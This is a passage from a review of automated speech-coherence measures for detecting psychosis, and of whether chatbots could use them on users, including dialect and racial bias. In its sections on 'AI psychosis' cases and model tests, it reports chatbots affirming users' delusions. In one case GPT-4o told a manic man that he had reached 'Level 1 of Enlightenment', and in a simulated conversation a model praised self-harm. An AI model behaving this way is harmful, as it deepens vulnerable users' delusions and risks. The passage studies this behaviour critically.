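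It is unclear whether patients have lower coherence scores than healthy people. *Systematic evaluation of semantic similarity across language models for schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Nikzad, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 patients with 76 volunteers, using six ways of turning language into vectors. In most comparisons the patients' speech had higher semantic similarity, the opposite of what the usual theory predicts. Repetition may explain this, since a person who keeps returning to the same subject will produce neighbouring sentences with similar vectors. A program that treated low coherence as a warning sign could therefore rate some of these patients as healthier than the volunteers.

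### Tracking severity

Software that tracks severity has to match human ratings, and human raters do not fully agree. Two annotators rated derailment in the diaries that Li and colleagues used, with a weighted kappa of 0.71. Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. The annotators worked from transcripts, so clinicians who interview patients in person might agree more or less.

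A rough calculation shows that disagreement between annotators explains only a small part of the mismatch between the software's scores and their ratings. If one annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.71, the average of two annotators' ratings has a reliability of about 0.83. A program that measured derailment perfectly would then correlate with that average at about 0.91, while the best programs tested on these diaries reach about 0.55.

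Using a bigger language model doesn't seem to close the gap. Li and colleagues used eight small Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a Llama model with 405 billion. They calculated the perplexity of 310 diaries by people who hear voices and of interviews with 39 men with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

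| Recordings | Value kept for each transcript | Best small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | Highest perplexity | 0.486 | 0.457 |
| Diaries | Average perplexity | 0.251 | 0.371 |
| Interviews | Highest perplexity | 0.482 | 0.249 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a large model predicts unusual speech more easily because it has learned from so much text. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. For the highest perplexity, they tried 40 combinations of small model and window length but only one with the large model, so the small models had more chances to score well by luck. With the same 64-token window, the small models scored between 0.440 and 0.486 on the diaries, about the same as the large one. The gap is wider in the interviews, but with 39 people, a correlation of 0.48 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

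Adding the timing of speech may improve accuracy a little. *Reading Between the Lines* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined semantic coherence with the number and length of pauses. It used the same collection of diaries, picture descriptions by 72 people with first-episode psychosis, and dream reports by 43 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. In the first version of the paper, the combined program identified severe thought disorder in the picture descriptions with an AUC of 83.7 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for coherence alone.

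AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen severe case than to a randomly chosen non-severe one. Random scores would give 50 percent. The share of people whom the program classifies correctly is a different figure, which depends on where a developer sets the threshold. Everyone in this study had psychosis, and 35 of the 72 counted as severe, so the 83.7 percent measures how well the program ranked patients against each other. The study didn't test whether the program could tell a patient from a member of the general public.

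A revised version of the paper dropped the AUC figures and scored each picture description separately rather than each person. The combined program's correlation with the ratings of picture descriptions fell from 0.649 to 0.403. Much of the fall may be because a single description is noisier than an average over three, but the change shows how much a reported figure can depend on the analysts' choices. Including audible pauses in the analysis, which typed messages lack, raised the average correlation across the three sets of recordings from 0.413 to 0.455. In the diaries, the most natural speech of the three, it rose only from 0.544 to 0.545.

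A language model that filled in a rating scale itself matched clinicians most closely. For *Automated scoring of the Thought and Language Disorder Scale in schizophrenia*, Iannotta, Ceparano and colleagues (2025) recorded interviews with 33 patients in Naples. Two psychiatrists rated the patients on the Thought and Language Disorder scale (TALD), and a language model independently scored the recordings. The intraclass correlation for total scores, which reaches 1 only when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.84. Because there were so few patients, the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 0.94, so the true agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

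Agreement also varied between symptoms. Weighted kappa was 0.86 for derailment and 0.63 for tangentiality, but only 0.25 for logorrhoea, or excessive talking. Voppel and colleagues treat logorrhoea as broadly equivalent to pressure of speech on Andreasen's scale, so the low agreement is a weakness if the aim is to notice mania.

The model also gave higher scores than the psychiatrists, by about 3.5 points on averages of 24 to 25. A clinician could allow for this in a group of known patients. In healthy people, it might lead the model to report thought disorder where there is none, but Iannotta and colleagues could not check this because their study included no healthy people. They also do not report how well the two psychiatrists agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether 0.84 is close to the human level.

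The largest study of this kind, *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026), pooled recordings of 453 patients from ten countries. Of the 14 earlier studies it reviewed, 11 had fewer than 50 patients. Its programs used only the sound of the voice, not the words, to predict clinicians' ratings of eight symptoms on a scale from 1 to 7. For conceptual disorganisation, the item closest to thought disorder, the predictions were typically off by 1.1 points and explained 32 percent of the variation between patients.

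Most of the patients had low ratings, so giving every patient the average score would have produced an error of only about 1.3, compared with the program's 1.1. The program's errors also grew with the severity of the symptom, so it was least reliable for the most disorganised patients.

The way He and colleagues chose their final programs probably inflated their results too. Researchers normally set aside some patients as a test set and use it only once, at the end, because a program can fit the quirks of the data used to develop it. He and colleagues set aside a tenth of their patients, but then used those patients to choose among 16 algorithms and three sets of features. The highest score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they reported the best of their 40 combinations.

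He and colleagues tested their programs on five new patients, each recorded twice. The error for conceptual disorganisation was only 0.67, but all ten ratings were between 1 and 3, and guessing 2.5 every time would have given the same error.

### Whether the scores measure thought disorder

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A semantic coherence score could separate patients from volunteers without measuring thought disorder, because the groups differ in many other ways. One test is whether clinicians judge people with lower coherence scores to have more thought disorder.

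Hitczenko and colleagues ran this test on 36 people at high risk of psychosis and 41 healthy volunteers. Everyone described four personal memories, such as a challenge they had overcome. The researchers calculated semantic coherence in 13 ways. The volunteers scored significantly higher than the high-risk group on three of these measures, but none of these differences remained significant once the researchers corrected for making 13 comparisons. Among the high-risk people, one of the three measures had a correlation of −0.08 with the rating for disorganised communication. A good measure would have shown a strong negative correlation.

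Sentence length predicted the coherence score much better, with a correlation of 0.66. When a program averages the words of a long sentence, unusual words tend to cancel out, so two long sentences look alike whatever they are about. To test this effect, Hitczenko and colleagues replaced every word in the transcripts with a random one, kept the sentences the same length, and recalculated the scores. The volunteers, who spoke in slightly longer sentences, scored as more coherent in all 1,000 repetitions.

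The real difference between the groups was larger than in about 96 percent of these random versions, so the words contributed something. But a measure that can rank one set of random words above another is a poor basis for judging a person's thinking. Sentence length also varies with people's backgrounds, so judging them by this measure may be unfair.

In *Construct validity for computational linguistic metrics in individuals at clinical risk*, Bilgrami, Sarac and colleagues (2022) found that semantic coherence was significantly correlated with the severity of positive thought disorder among 60 high-risk people. As they had predicted, sentence length and the use of determiners were correlated with negative thought disorder.

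The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hitczenko and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.08 in 36 people, which is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.4, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. Their ratings also came from the SIPS, the interview for psychosis risk. They found no significant correlation between coherence and three of its items, or its totals for positive, negative and disorganised symptoms, but only one of those items is about disorganised communication. Interviewers score that item partly by asking people whether others have trouble understanding them, and a person's answer may have little to do with how they describe four memories. Bilgrami and colleagues used Andreasen's scale, which rates speech itself in much more detail, so theirs is the fairer test of coherence. Even so, a statistically significant correlation in 60 people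 may still be too weak to be much use in assessing any one of them.

Evidence from patients who are already psychotic is also mixed. Morgan and colleagues compared their measures with ratings on another scale, the Thought and Language Index. After correction for multiple tests, speech graphs and word count were associated with negative thought disorder, but no measure was associated with positive thought disorder, which includes derailment. Speech graphs and semantic coherence were also not significantly associated with each other, so they are unlikely to both be good measures of the same thing.

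### Transcription errors

A program that works from recordings must first turn them into text, and its mistakes can look like the speaker's. If it transcribes "I took my meds" as "I took my maids", an ordinary sentence becomes a strange one and the coherence score may drop.

Chen and colleagues checked this on 303 of the diaries by comparing transcripts from WhisperX, a recent speech-recognition program, with transcripts typed by people. WhisperX made about 14.5 errors per 100 words, compared with 21.3 for the basic Whisper program, partly because it invented less text. Errors were somewhat more common in diaries with more severe derailment (a correlation of 0.24). A coherence score could therefore appear to measure only thought disorder when it partly measures how hard the recording was to transcribe. Someone who thinks clearly but has a bad microphone could get a low score for the same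 reason.

The program must also determine where each spoken sentence ends. Chen and colleagues compared a standard tool that splits text by its punctuation with the divisions WhisperX made while processing the audio. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.413 with the standard tool and 0.348 with WhisperX's divisions. The recordings and the method of scoring coherence were the same, so the difference comes entirely from where the software put the breaks. It is larger than the gain from adding pauses.

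## Whether form tells a chatbot more than content does

Typed messages need no transcription, and users usually mark where their sentences end, so a chatbot avoids two problems with analyzing recorded speech. In most other respects, the form of chat is harder to score than that of a recording. Even a score that worked on chat might not be useful, because a model can also read what a user claims, and many people in the reported chatbot cases claimed alarming things.

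### From recorded speech to typed chat

Clinical studies usually give people something to talk about. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* covers 15 studies, which most often used open-ended interviews or the Thematic Apperception Test, in which a person makes up a story about an ambiguous picture. The person talks at some length and cannot delete anything they have said. The researcher knows what the person was asked to talk about, and so can tell when they stray from it.

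A chat has no set subject. Someone drafting a wedding speech might type "shorter", then "no, keep the bit about gran", then "can you freeze buttercream". All three messages are sensible, but a program that compared each one with the next would find almost no shared meaning. Including the chatbot's replies would help with the first two messages, which refer to a draft, but not the third, and the similarity score would then partly measure how well the chatbot stays on topic.

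Pasted text is a worse problem. If a user pastes in a tenancy agreement, a coherence score measures the writing of the landlord's lawyer rather than the user's. A pasted error log would have very high perplexity, while an email already edited by a writing assistant would look orderly whatever state the user was in. Typing errors and autocorrect put odd words into ordinary sentences, and dictation adds transcription errors.

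Users can also delete a rambling paragraph before sending it, so the same person might seem more organised in chat than in an interview. But a chatbot can't prompt them to explain by looking puzzled, which could make them seem less organised. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The loss of pauses may not matter much for derailment, since adding them barely improved the scoring of recorded diaries, but it matters more for pressure of speech. A chatbot company has time stamps, and 300 messages between midnight and 5 a.m. could be a sign of mania. But this pattern concerns when someone writes rather than how they put sentences together, and a student with a deadline could produce it too.

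### Handwritten stories and Reddit posts

Gupta, Hespos and colleagues (2018) studied writing directly in *Automated analysis of written narratives reveals abnormalities in referential cohesion*, with 84 participants aged 13 to 24, about half of them at high risk of psychosis. Participants had up to ten minutes to write a story by hand about a drawing of a woman washing dishes while two children take cookies from a jar. An assistant typed up the stories word for word, and a program measured how often sentences shared words, since repeated words help tie a text together.

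The program measured three kinds of overlap, both between neighbouring sentences and across the whole story. Of these six measures, only "stem overlap" between neighbouring sentences differed between the groups, averaging 0.29 in the high-risk group and 0.40 in the controls (p = 0.04). Stem overlap counts two sentences as linked if a noun in one shares its root with a word in the other, as "swimmer" does with "swims".

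A difference that weak would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six tests. There is still some reason to take it seriously, because high-risk participants with less overlap also tended to have more disorganised symptoms (a correlation of −0.31). But individual scores varied a lot. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that, given one story from each group, choosing the one with less overlap would identify the high-risk writer about 63 percent of the time. The stories also averaged 137 words and were on a subject the researchers had chosen, so they are more like the clinical recordings than like chat.

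Social media posts are closer to chat, but researchers rarely know who wrote them. For *On the interface between linguistics, computer science and psychiatry* (2026), Miranda e Silva, Rodrigues and Vital Brazil collected 31,278 Reddit posts, half of them by 183 users who said they had schizophrenia, either in a profile tag or in a statement such as "I am schizophrenic". Of these users, 124 also wrote that they had a diagnosis, but no clinician assessed anyone. The label also covered all of a person's posts, whether they wrote them during an episode or while well, so it doesn't show whether their thinking was disorganised when they wrote a particular post.

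The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to tell the two groups' posts apart. It was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it wrongly attributed 1,019 of 3,155 control posts to people with schizophrenia. The accuracy figure may be too high. The paper describes dividing the posts into training and test sets but does not mention keeping each person's posts together. If the same people appeared in both sets, the model could have gained some accuracy by recognising individual writers.

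The model also used content. Miranda e Silva and colleagues had removed most mental health forums, but they kept 18 posts from a medical forum as a check. The model was more likely to correctly identify a post as coming from someone with schizophrenia if the post named the illness or a drug for it. Eighteen posts are weak evidence, but they also cite an earlier study with lighter filtering, in which a similar model scored above 0.9, compared with 0.70 for theirs on the same measure. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that some impressive results on social media come from what people write about.

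Longer posts were easier to classify, and the average post had 35 words. Miranda e Silva and colleagues cite research in which 30-second spoken stories, averaging about 38 words, were too short to reveal the grammatical signs of schizophrenia. A single request to a chatbot will often be even shorter, so a usable score would probably have to combine many messages on different subjects.

### Whether the reported cases are fluent

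A common objection to watching for incoherence is that it would miss the people who most need help. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, write that cases linked to chatbots centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack thought disorder. If they are right, most of these users would resemble the writer of the radio message, whose request for a table of broadcasts would score very high for coherence.

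The claim is plausible, because someone who spends three weeks developing a theory with a chatbot, as Allan Brooks did, has to keep to the subject fairly well. But Nicholls and colleagues did not test it. They cite earlier work by Morrin and colleagues, and they gave the fictional user in their experiment no thought disorder, to match the claim. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) says more cautiously that such cases "often" lack conceptual disorganisation, and it refers to media reports going back to 2021. News stories are a poor sample for this purpose, because a journalist would struggle to use a transcript that nobody can follow.

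Clinical case reports are better evidence because someone examined the patient, but their findings are more mixed. Two support the claim. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He had no formal thought disorder. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) describes a software developer with paranoid delusions and notes how systematic her interpretations were.

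Three other patients did have disordered speech when doctors saw them. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. She entered hospital agitated and disorganised, with pressured speech and flight of ideas (rapid jumping from one idea to another). *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports pressured speech, grandiose delusions and hallucinations in a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, so a physical illness may have affected her speech.

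The most informative case is in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his thirties had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, then slept about five hours over six nights while talking to GPT-4o about his spiritual awakening. In hospital his speech was pressured, rapid and full of unnecessary detail, and he had flight of ideas. He gave his doctors the complete transcript of a conversation that began after the drug use and continued in the emergency department.

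That transcript could have shown whether pressured speech looks disorganised when typed, but Shah and Morrin describe only its content. The man said he had "cracked the code", and asked whether he had created a parallel universe and whether he could become a billionaire. He also reported insomnia and asked what mania was. The content of his messages was reason enough for concern without any analysis of their form, but GPT-4o still told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment".

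Records from a large American medical provider also fit poorly with the idea that these patients have delusions and little else. Of the 28 patients in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. None had delusional disorder, the diagnosis for people who have delusions without the other main symptoms of schizophrenia. But the study does not report how the patients spoke, and eight of the 28 had only an "unspecified" diagnosis.

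So the evidence supports the part of the claim about delusions much better than the part about orderly speech. A detector of incoherence would certainly miss some of these people. It might miss most of them, because pressured speech loses its speed and loudness in writing, and a hospital examination shows someone at their worst, perhaps months after the conversations began. But none of these reports describes how coherent the patients' typed messages were.

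### How well models read delusional content

A model that relies mainly on content must be able to recognise a delusion and respond sensibly. Nicholls and colleagues tested this in the study that 404 Media described, using the delusion that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher played the user, a depressed and withdrawn man called Lee. The team gave five models none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same test prompts. Human raters then scored the replies.

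GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the conversation grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Since Nicholls and colleagues gave Lee no thought disorder, the two safer models must have relied mainly on what he and the chatbot said. This shows that content can be enough, at least for a delusion as obvious as his, but not whether form would have helped with a less obvious case.

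Weaker models have more trouble. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 fictional people from 40 publicly reported cases and had a language model play them in 4,200 conversations with six models, each 16 turns long. Every person had two versions. Both became steadily more distressed, ending with thoughts of harming themselves or others, but one also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was a god. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the delusion.

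The delusion made some models much less safe. In the final, most dangerous phase, the small open-weight model OLMo-3-7B pointed the user towards help in 37.2 percent of its replies to people who were only distressed, but in 8.3 percent of those to people who were also deluded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost unaffected. They confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies, compared with 41 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61 percent for the three smaller models.

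The models detected the distress but did not act on it when the user had a delusional explanation. When the researchers asked them to rate the distress during the final phase, they called it moderate in at least 88 percent of turns, with or without a delusion. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B identified self-harm as a danger in the ordinary conversation but praised it as meaningful in the delusional one.

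Aquilina and colleagues then had the four open-weight models assess the user's distress before each reply. When users were only distressed, the assessment cut the odds of a more harmful rating to about a third (an odds ratio of 0.36). With delusional framing, the odds ratio was 2.69 times as high, or about 0.97, which is almost no change. The claim in their abstract that the assessment "backfires" under delusional framing is stronger than this result, in which the benefit disappeared but the replies did not become more harmful than before.

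Having the models assess delusion instead, and giving them guidance on how to reply, did reduce how often they confirmed false beliefs. But the reduction depended on how well each model detected delusions, which Aquilina and colleagues measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. Qwen3-30B reached 0.87 and OLMo only 0.33, because it missed 80 percent of the delusional turns. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake and flagged delusions in 62 percent of the turns that had none.

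These results concern only content, because the simulated users differed in what they believed but not in how well they organised their writing. They also cover just three kinds of delusion, none of them persecutory. And they may not match what users of the apps see, because Nicholls and colleagues worked through the API, the connection that developers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kinds of conversation through the API and through ChatGPT's ordinary chat page. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, while GPT-5 behaved worse on the chat page, by a smaller margin.

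Models can also find delusional content in real people's speech. In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 122 transcripts of diaries that people with at least moderate persecutory thoughts had recorded on their phones, and combined the models' answers by vote. The combined answers reached an F1 of 0.87 for whether a transcript contained delusional content and 0.78 for the type of content.

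The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because everyone in the study had persecutory thoughts. If 77 percent of the transcripts contained delusional content, a program that flagged all of them would also score 0.87. The study included no healthy people, so it cannot show how often the system would mistake a complaint about a real landlord for a delusion. The task is hard for experts too. The two psychologists who labelled the transcripts agreed only 62 percent of the time on whether a delusion was present, and a third expert settled their disagreements.

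One speaker felt that people were looking them up online for things to use against them, but added that such thoughts were irrational. The psychologists counted this as persecutory content. One model agreed, but changed its answer after the researchers had it debate another model, which argued that a person who doubts a belief cannot be deluded. To read content, a model must judge what someone believes and how firmly, and it can get this wrong even when every sentence is clear.

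A measure's name can also overstate what it measures. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues built a "DelusionScore" from 3,000 Reddit posts. Half came from forums on subjects such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and half from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. The program learned to tell the two sets apart with 93 percent accuracy. But when two people judged whether the language in 100 of the posts was delusion-related, they agreed with the forum-based labels only 80 percent of the time. The 93 percent figure therefore shows how well the program recognised which set of forums a post came from, which is an imperfect guide to whether its language is delusional.

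Shimgekar and colleagues then had a language model imitate Reddit users in 34-turn conversations with three chatbots. Scores rose during the conversation for imitations of people from the first set of forums and fell slightly for the others. Themes in these conversations included surveillance and grandiosity, but also astrology, climate change, and a theme whose typical words were "scene", "story", "character" and "book". A rising score could therefore mean that a simulated user was becoming more deluded, or that the conversation had turned to a novel. Shimgekar and colleagues call the score a proxy for language and make no clinical claims for it.

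### Testing whether form adds anything

A score for form could be accurate and still be useless to a chatbot if it flagged only people whose mental state was already clear from what they said. To test whether form adds anything, researchers would need real conversations, shared with the users' consent, and dated clinical assessments of those users. They could build one program that relied only on the content of the messages and another that relied on both content and form, then compare the two on people whose data was not used to build either.

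Suppose clinicians find psychosis or mania in 40 of 1,000 users. The program that uses only content finds 24 of the 40 and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960. The program finds 27 when form is added and the threshold is set so that it still wrongly flags 48. Adding form therefore finds three more people, which could easily be luck with only 40 cases. The comparison would mean little if the numbers of false flags differed, because any program can find more cases by flagging more people.

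Form is awkward to separate from content. A language model could rewrite every message in tidy prose that keeps each claim, so that the first program saw only the tidy version. But with the dentist message, the rewriter might supply connections that the user never made. Form is also most likely to be useful in messages like that one, which contain no false belief to notice. In the *JAMA Psychiatry* study, ChatGPT's replies to disorganised prompts were worse than its replies to delusional ones, so attention to form may be needed there. Nobody knows how many users write such messages because they are ill.

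Another approach is to compare users with themselves:

change = (today's score − the user's usual score) / the user's usual spread

Suppose Priya's messages usually score about 0.60 for coherence and Tom's about 0.45, each with a typical spread of 0.05. If both score 0.45 today, that is normal for Tom but three spreads below normal for Priya. A fixed cut-off would treat them alike, and one set at 0.50 would flag Tom on most ordinary days.

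Comparing someone's writing with their own past writing accounts for their stable habits, but their writing can also change for reasons unrelated to illness. Priya may have bought a new phone, started dictating or switched from essays to shopping lists. A fair comparison would use writing from similar tasks, and scores would need to change more often before an episode than when people have exams or a new baby.

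Illness that develops slowly is a further difficulty. Half of the Suffolk County patients had been ill for most of a year or longer before their first admission. A baseline from the past month would decline along with such a person, so the chatbot might never detect anything unusual. A baseline from years earlier would avoid this, but only if the person was using the chatbot then and the company had kept the data. People who first turn to a chatbot when they are already unwell would have no healthy baseline.

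There is a good case for looking at change over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that some users drift over days or weeks, and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. But it describes changes in conviction and behaviour, which a model could follow through content. Existing studies have not compared the form of a person's speech with that person's own baseline. Shimgekar and colleagues tracked imitated users within one conversation. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues used one diary from each participant, although the participants had recorded for 30 days, which would have allowed comparisons over time.

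Nobody appears to have published either test on real chatbot conversations. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco hope to come closer by studying patients' chat logs, according to the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. In MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, says he wants to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis and that companies might use to restrict access or alert parents. If the team finds such markers, it will still have to check whether they lie in how patients wrote or in what they wrote about.

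## Dialect and second-language speech

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. A speaker might type, "My sister be working Sundays, so she ain't called yet," which in standard American English would be, "My sister usually works Sundays, so she hasn't called yet." The "be" is grammatical and marks a habit, so the sister may or may not be working now. The two messages are equally well organised, but software may score them differently.

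### How software scores a dialect

The problem is clearest with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Models are trained mostly on standard English. Both messages above have ten words. Suppose a model gives every word of the standard version a probability of 1/10, for a perplexity of 10. If it gives the dialect version the same probabilities, except 1/10,000 for "be", the perplexity is about 20. That one word doubles the score, although a speaker of the dialect would find nothing odd in the sentence.

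Current models were trained on plenty of African American English from the internet and might adjust to it after a few sentences. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checks this by splitting matched passages into a beginning and a continuation, then measuring the perplexity of each continuation after each beginning. After a beginning in African American English, a model that treats the varieties alike should assign lower perplexity to a continuation in the same variety than to one in standard English. The paper concludes that models tend to correct the dialect instead.

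Dialect affects semantic coherence less directly. The program usually averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, so one "be" hardly changes the result. But the program may have a poor vector, or none, for a word that was rare in its training text, such as "finna" ("about to").

A chatbot might form an impression from a message without calculating a score. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues asked language models about the writers of texts in African American English and Standard American English. The models attached more negative traits to the writers of African American English and matched them with less prestigious jobs, although the texts did not mention race. The study did not ask about mental illness, and its models are now old, but a model that guesses someone's job from their dialect could plausibly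 guess at their mental health too. Andreasen told human raters not to count ethnic or regional idiom as incoherence, but a model will not reliably follow that rule unless its developer trains it to and tests whether it does.

### Race and coherence scores

Hitczenko and colleagues studied high-risk people and healthy volunteers and found that coherence scores partly reflected sentence length. Black participants' speech scored as less coherent than white participants' speech, but their sentences were also shorter, averaging 26 words compared with 32. When the researchers put race, sentence length and a reading-test score into one statistical model, only sentence length significantly predicted coherence.

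This is therefore not good evidence that the program penalised a dialect. The study recorded participants' race but not which variety of English they spoke, and only seven of the healthy volunteers were Black. But a Black user whom such a program wrongly flagged would be just as badly off whether the cause was dialect or short sentences.

The racial difference also casts doubt on the study's main comparison. Black people made up 37 percent of the high-risk group and 17 percent of the healthy volunteers. A measure that gives Black speakers lower scores would make the high-risk group look less coherent even if being at risk had no effect on speech.

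In a broader editorial, *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology*, the same team (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) warns that software can magnify racial disparities that many people expect it to reduce. Developers have often trained their programs mainly on samples from white people. Programs also learn from human ratings, which may already be biased. Subject matter can differ too. In one study of personal narratives, Black participants focused more on danger and adversity, and white participants more on personal growth. Spoken messages also have to be transcribed, and automated voice tools make about twice as many errors on Black people's speech as on white people's.

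The editorial overstates the evidence when it says that algorithms tended to rate Black participants without symptoms as having speech consistent with thought disorder. That was true of the seven volunteers, but the original paper was more cautious and called for a larger study.

Minor, Lundin and colleagues (2023), in *Automated measures of speech content and speech organization in schizophrenia*, collected repeated speech samples from people with schizophrenia, 101 of them over six months. Several automated measures varied with race, income and education. Some of these differences might reflect how ill the participants were, since all of them had schizophrenia. But Minor and colleagues also warn that the tools may introduce bias against some groups.

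### Stories that move by association

People also learn different ways of organising a story. In "Sharing Time" (1981), the American researcher Sarah Michaels described a first-grade classroom where children took turns telling the class about something that had happened to them. White children tended to stay on one clearly stated topic. Some Black children, especially girls, told what Michaels called topic-associating stories, a series of episodes linked by an implied theme. One girl talked about a trip to the beach, then a birthday present, then carrying a friend on her back. The teacher often could not tell where such a story was going, and interrupted to ask the child to talk about one important thing.

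Michaels and Courtney Cazden later had one adult re-record children's stories in standard English, to hide the children's race, and played the recordings to a few other adults. White listeners tended to find the topic-associating stories incoherent, and some suspected that the child had emotional or family problems. Black listeners found the same stories easy to follow and thought the child was bright.

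A chatbot that treated loose association as a clinical signal would make much the same inference as these listeners. A topic-associating story can fit Andreasen's description of derailment. Whether the links between its episodes are missing or just unstated depends partly on what the listener knows. Typed text makes the links harder to recognize because it lacks the rhythm and intonation that the children used to mark many of the shifts between episodes.

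The finding is also a problem for the intermediate view, which requires the model to describe a message as hard to follow without drawing conclusions about the writer. If a model has more trouble following some groups' stories, it will tell those users more often that it can't follow how their paragraphs fit together. That is much less harmful than suggesting psychosis, but it could become tiresome. It is unclear how often this would happen, since Michaels studied six-year-olds talking to a class, not adults typing to a chatbot.

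### Diagnoses as training data

A developer might reply that psychiatrists are biased too, so software only needs to do better than they do. There is a racial gap in diagnoses to explain. van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, pooled 19 estimates and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.07 times as high for Black Americans as for white Americans (95 percent confidence interval 1.64 to 2.61). If 20 percent of a clinic's white patients had the diagnosis, this odds ratio would mean that about 34 percent of its Black patients had it. The results differed widely between studies, and the pooled figure does not adjust for income or other differences between the groups.

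One explanation is misdiagnosis. *The weaponization of medicine* gives the example of a patient who says people are "out to get me". A white psychologist might hear a paranoid delusion, while a Black psychologist might find the remark reasonable from someone the police have stopped seven times in a month. Clinicians may also mistake psychotic depression or the effects of drugs for schizophrenia.

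If clinicians' impressions fully explained the racial gap in schizophrenia diagnosis, it should shrink a lot when clinicians have to ask everyone the same questions. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) compared 14 studies that used structured interviews with 41 that did not. The odds ratio was 1.77 with structured interviews and 2.43 without. The difference was not statistically significant, so structured interviews may help a little or not at all.

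The other main explanation is that psychosis really is more common among Black Americans, because discrimination, trauma and poverty raise the risk. Black Americans also report more psychotic experiences in surveys, where no clinician makes a diagnosis. According to an interview with the psychiatrist Mark Olfson in Psychiatric Times (2026), a nationally representative household study also found a higher prevalence of schizophrenia-spectrum disorders among Black adults. The study used structured interviews and did not rely on hospital admissions to find participants.

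Both lines of evidence are subject to bias. Interviewers still have to interpret the answers, and questionnaires can work differently across groups. On one screening questionnaire, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis rated themselves at least as severely as people who were. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody yet knows how much of the gap each accounts for. It is also unclear how much comes from clinicians misreading the form of speech, since a diagnosis can rest on delusions and hallucinations as well.

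Software can reproduce errors in diagnosis without knowing anyone's race. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group have schizophrenia. The clinicians diagnose all 200 correctly, but they also give the diagnosis to 60 Black and 20 white patients who really have mood disorders. A developer then trains a program on recordings of the patients, using the clinic's diagnoses as the right answers. Any feature of speech that is more common among the clinic's Black patients will help the program predict the diagnosis.

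If the program learns to match the clinicians perfectly, it will be wrong about 60 of the 160 Black patients it flags and 20 of the 120 white patients. Yet a test against the clinic's records would show 100 percent accuracy. A more accurate program that did not flag the 80 misdiagnosed patients would score lower on the same test. *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* (Fields, Black and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a program trained on records of misdiagnosis may perpetuate or worsen the errors.

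A coherence score avoids part of this problem because no diagnoses go into calculating it. But the problem returns if the developer chooses the cut-off that best matches psychiatrists' diagnoses. Training on ratings of thought disorder instead of diagnoses would help only if the raters understood the dialects they heard.

### Coherence in other languages

Chatbots serve people in dozens of languages, and a speech measure that works in one may fail in another. Parola and colleagues (2023) tested 14 published coherence measures on 187 people with schizophrenia and 200 controls, who described short animations of moving triangles in Danish, German or Chinese. Only one measure, which compares each stretch of speech with the one two places later, gave consistent results across the three languages. On some other measures, German and Chinese patients scored lower than controls, as the usual theory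 predicts, but Danish patients scored higher.

*Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* found a similar pattern when it used the language model BERT to measure how close neighbouring words were in meaning. Closer words went with greater coherence in English but lower coherence in Chinese, with no significant relationship in Danish. A company that set a cut-off using English speakers and applied it to Chinese speakers could flag the more coherent users and miss the less coherent ones.

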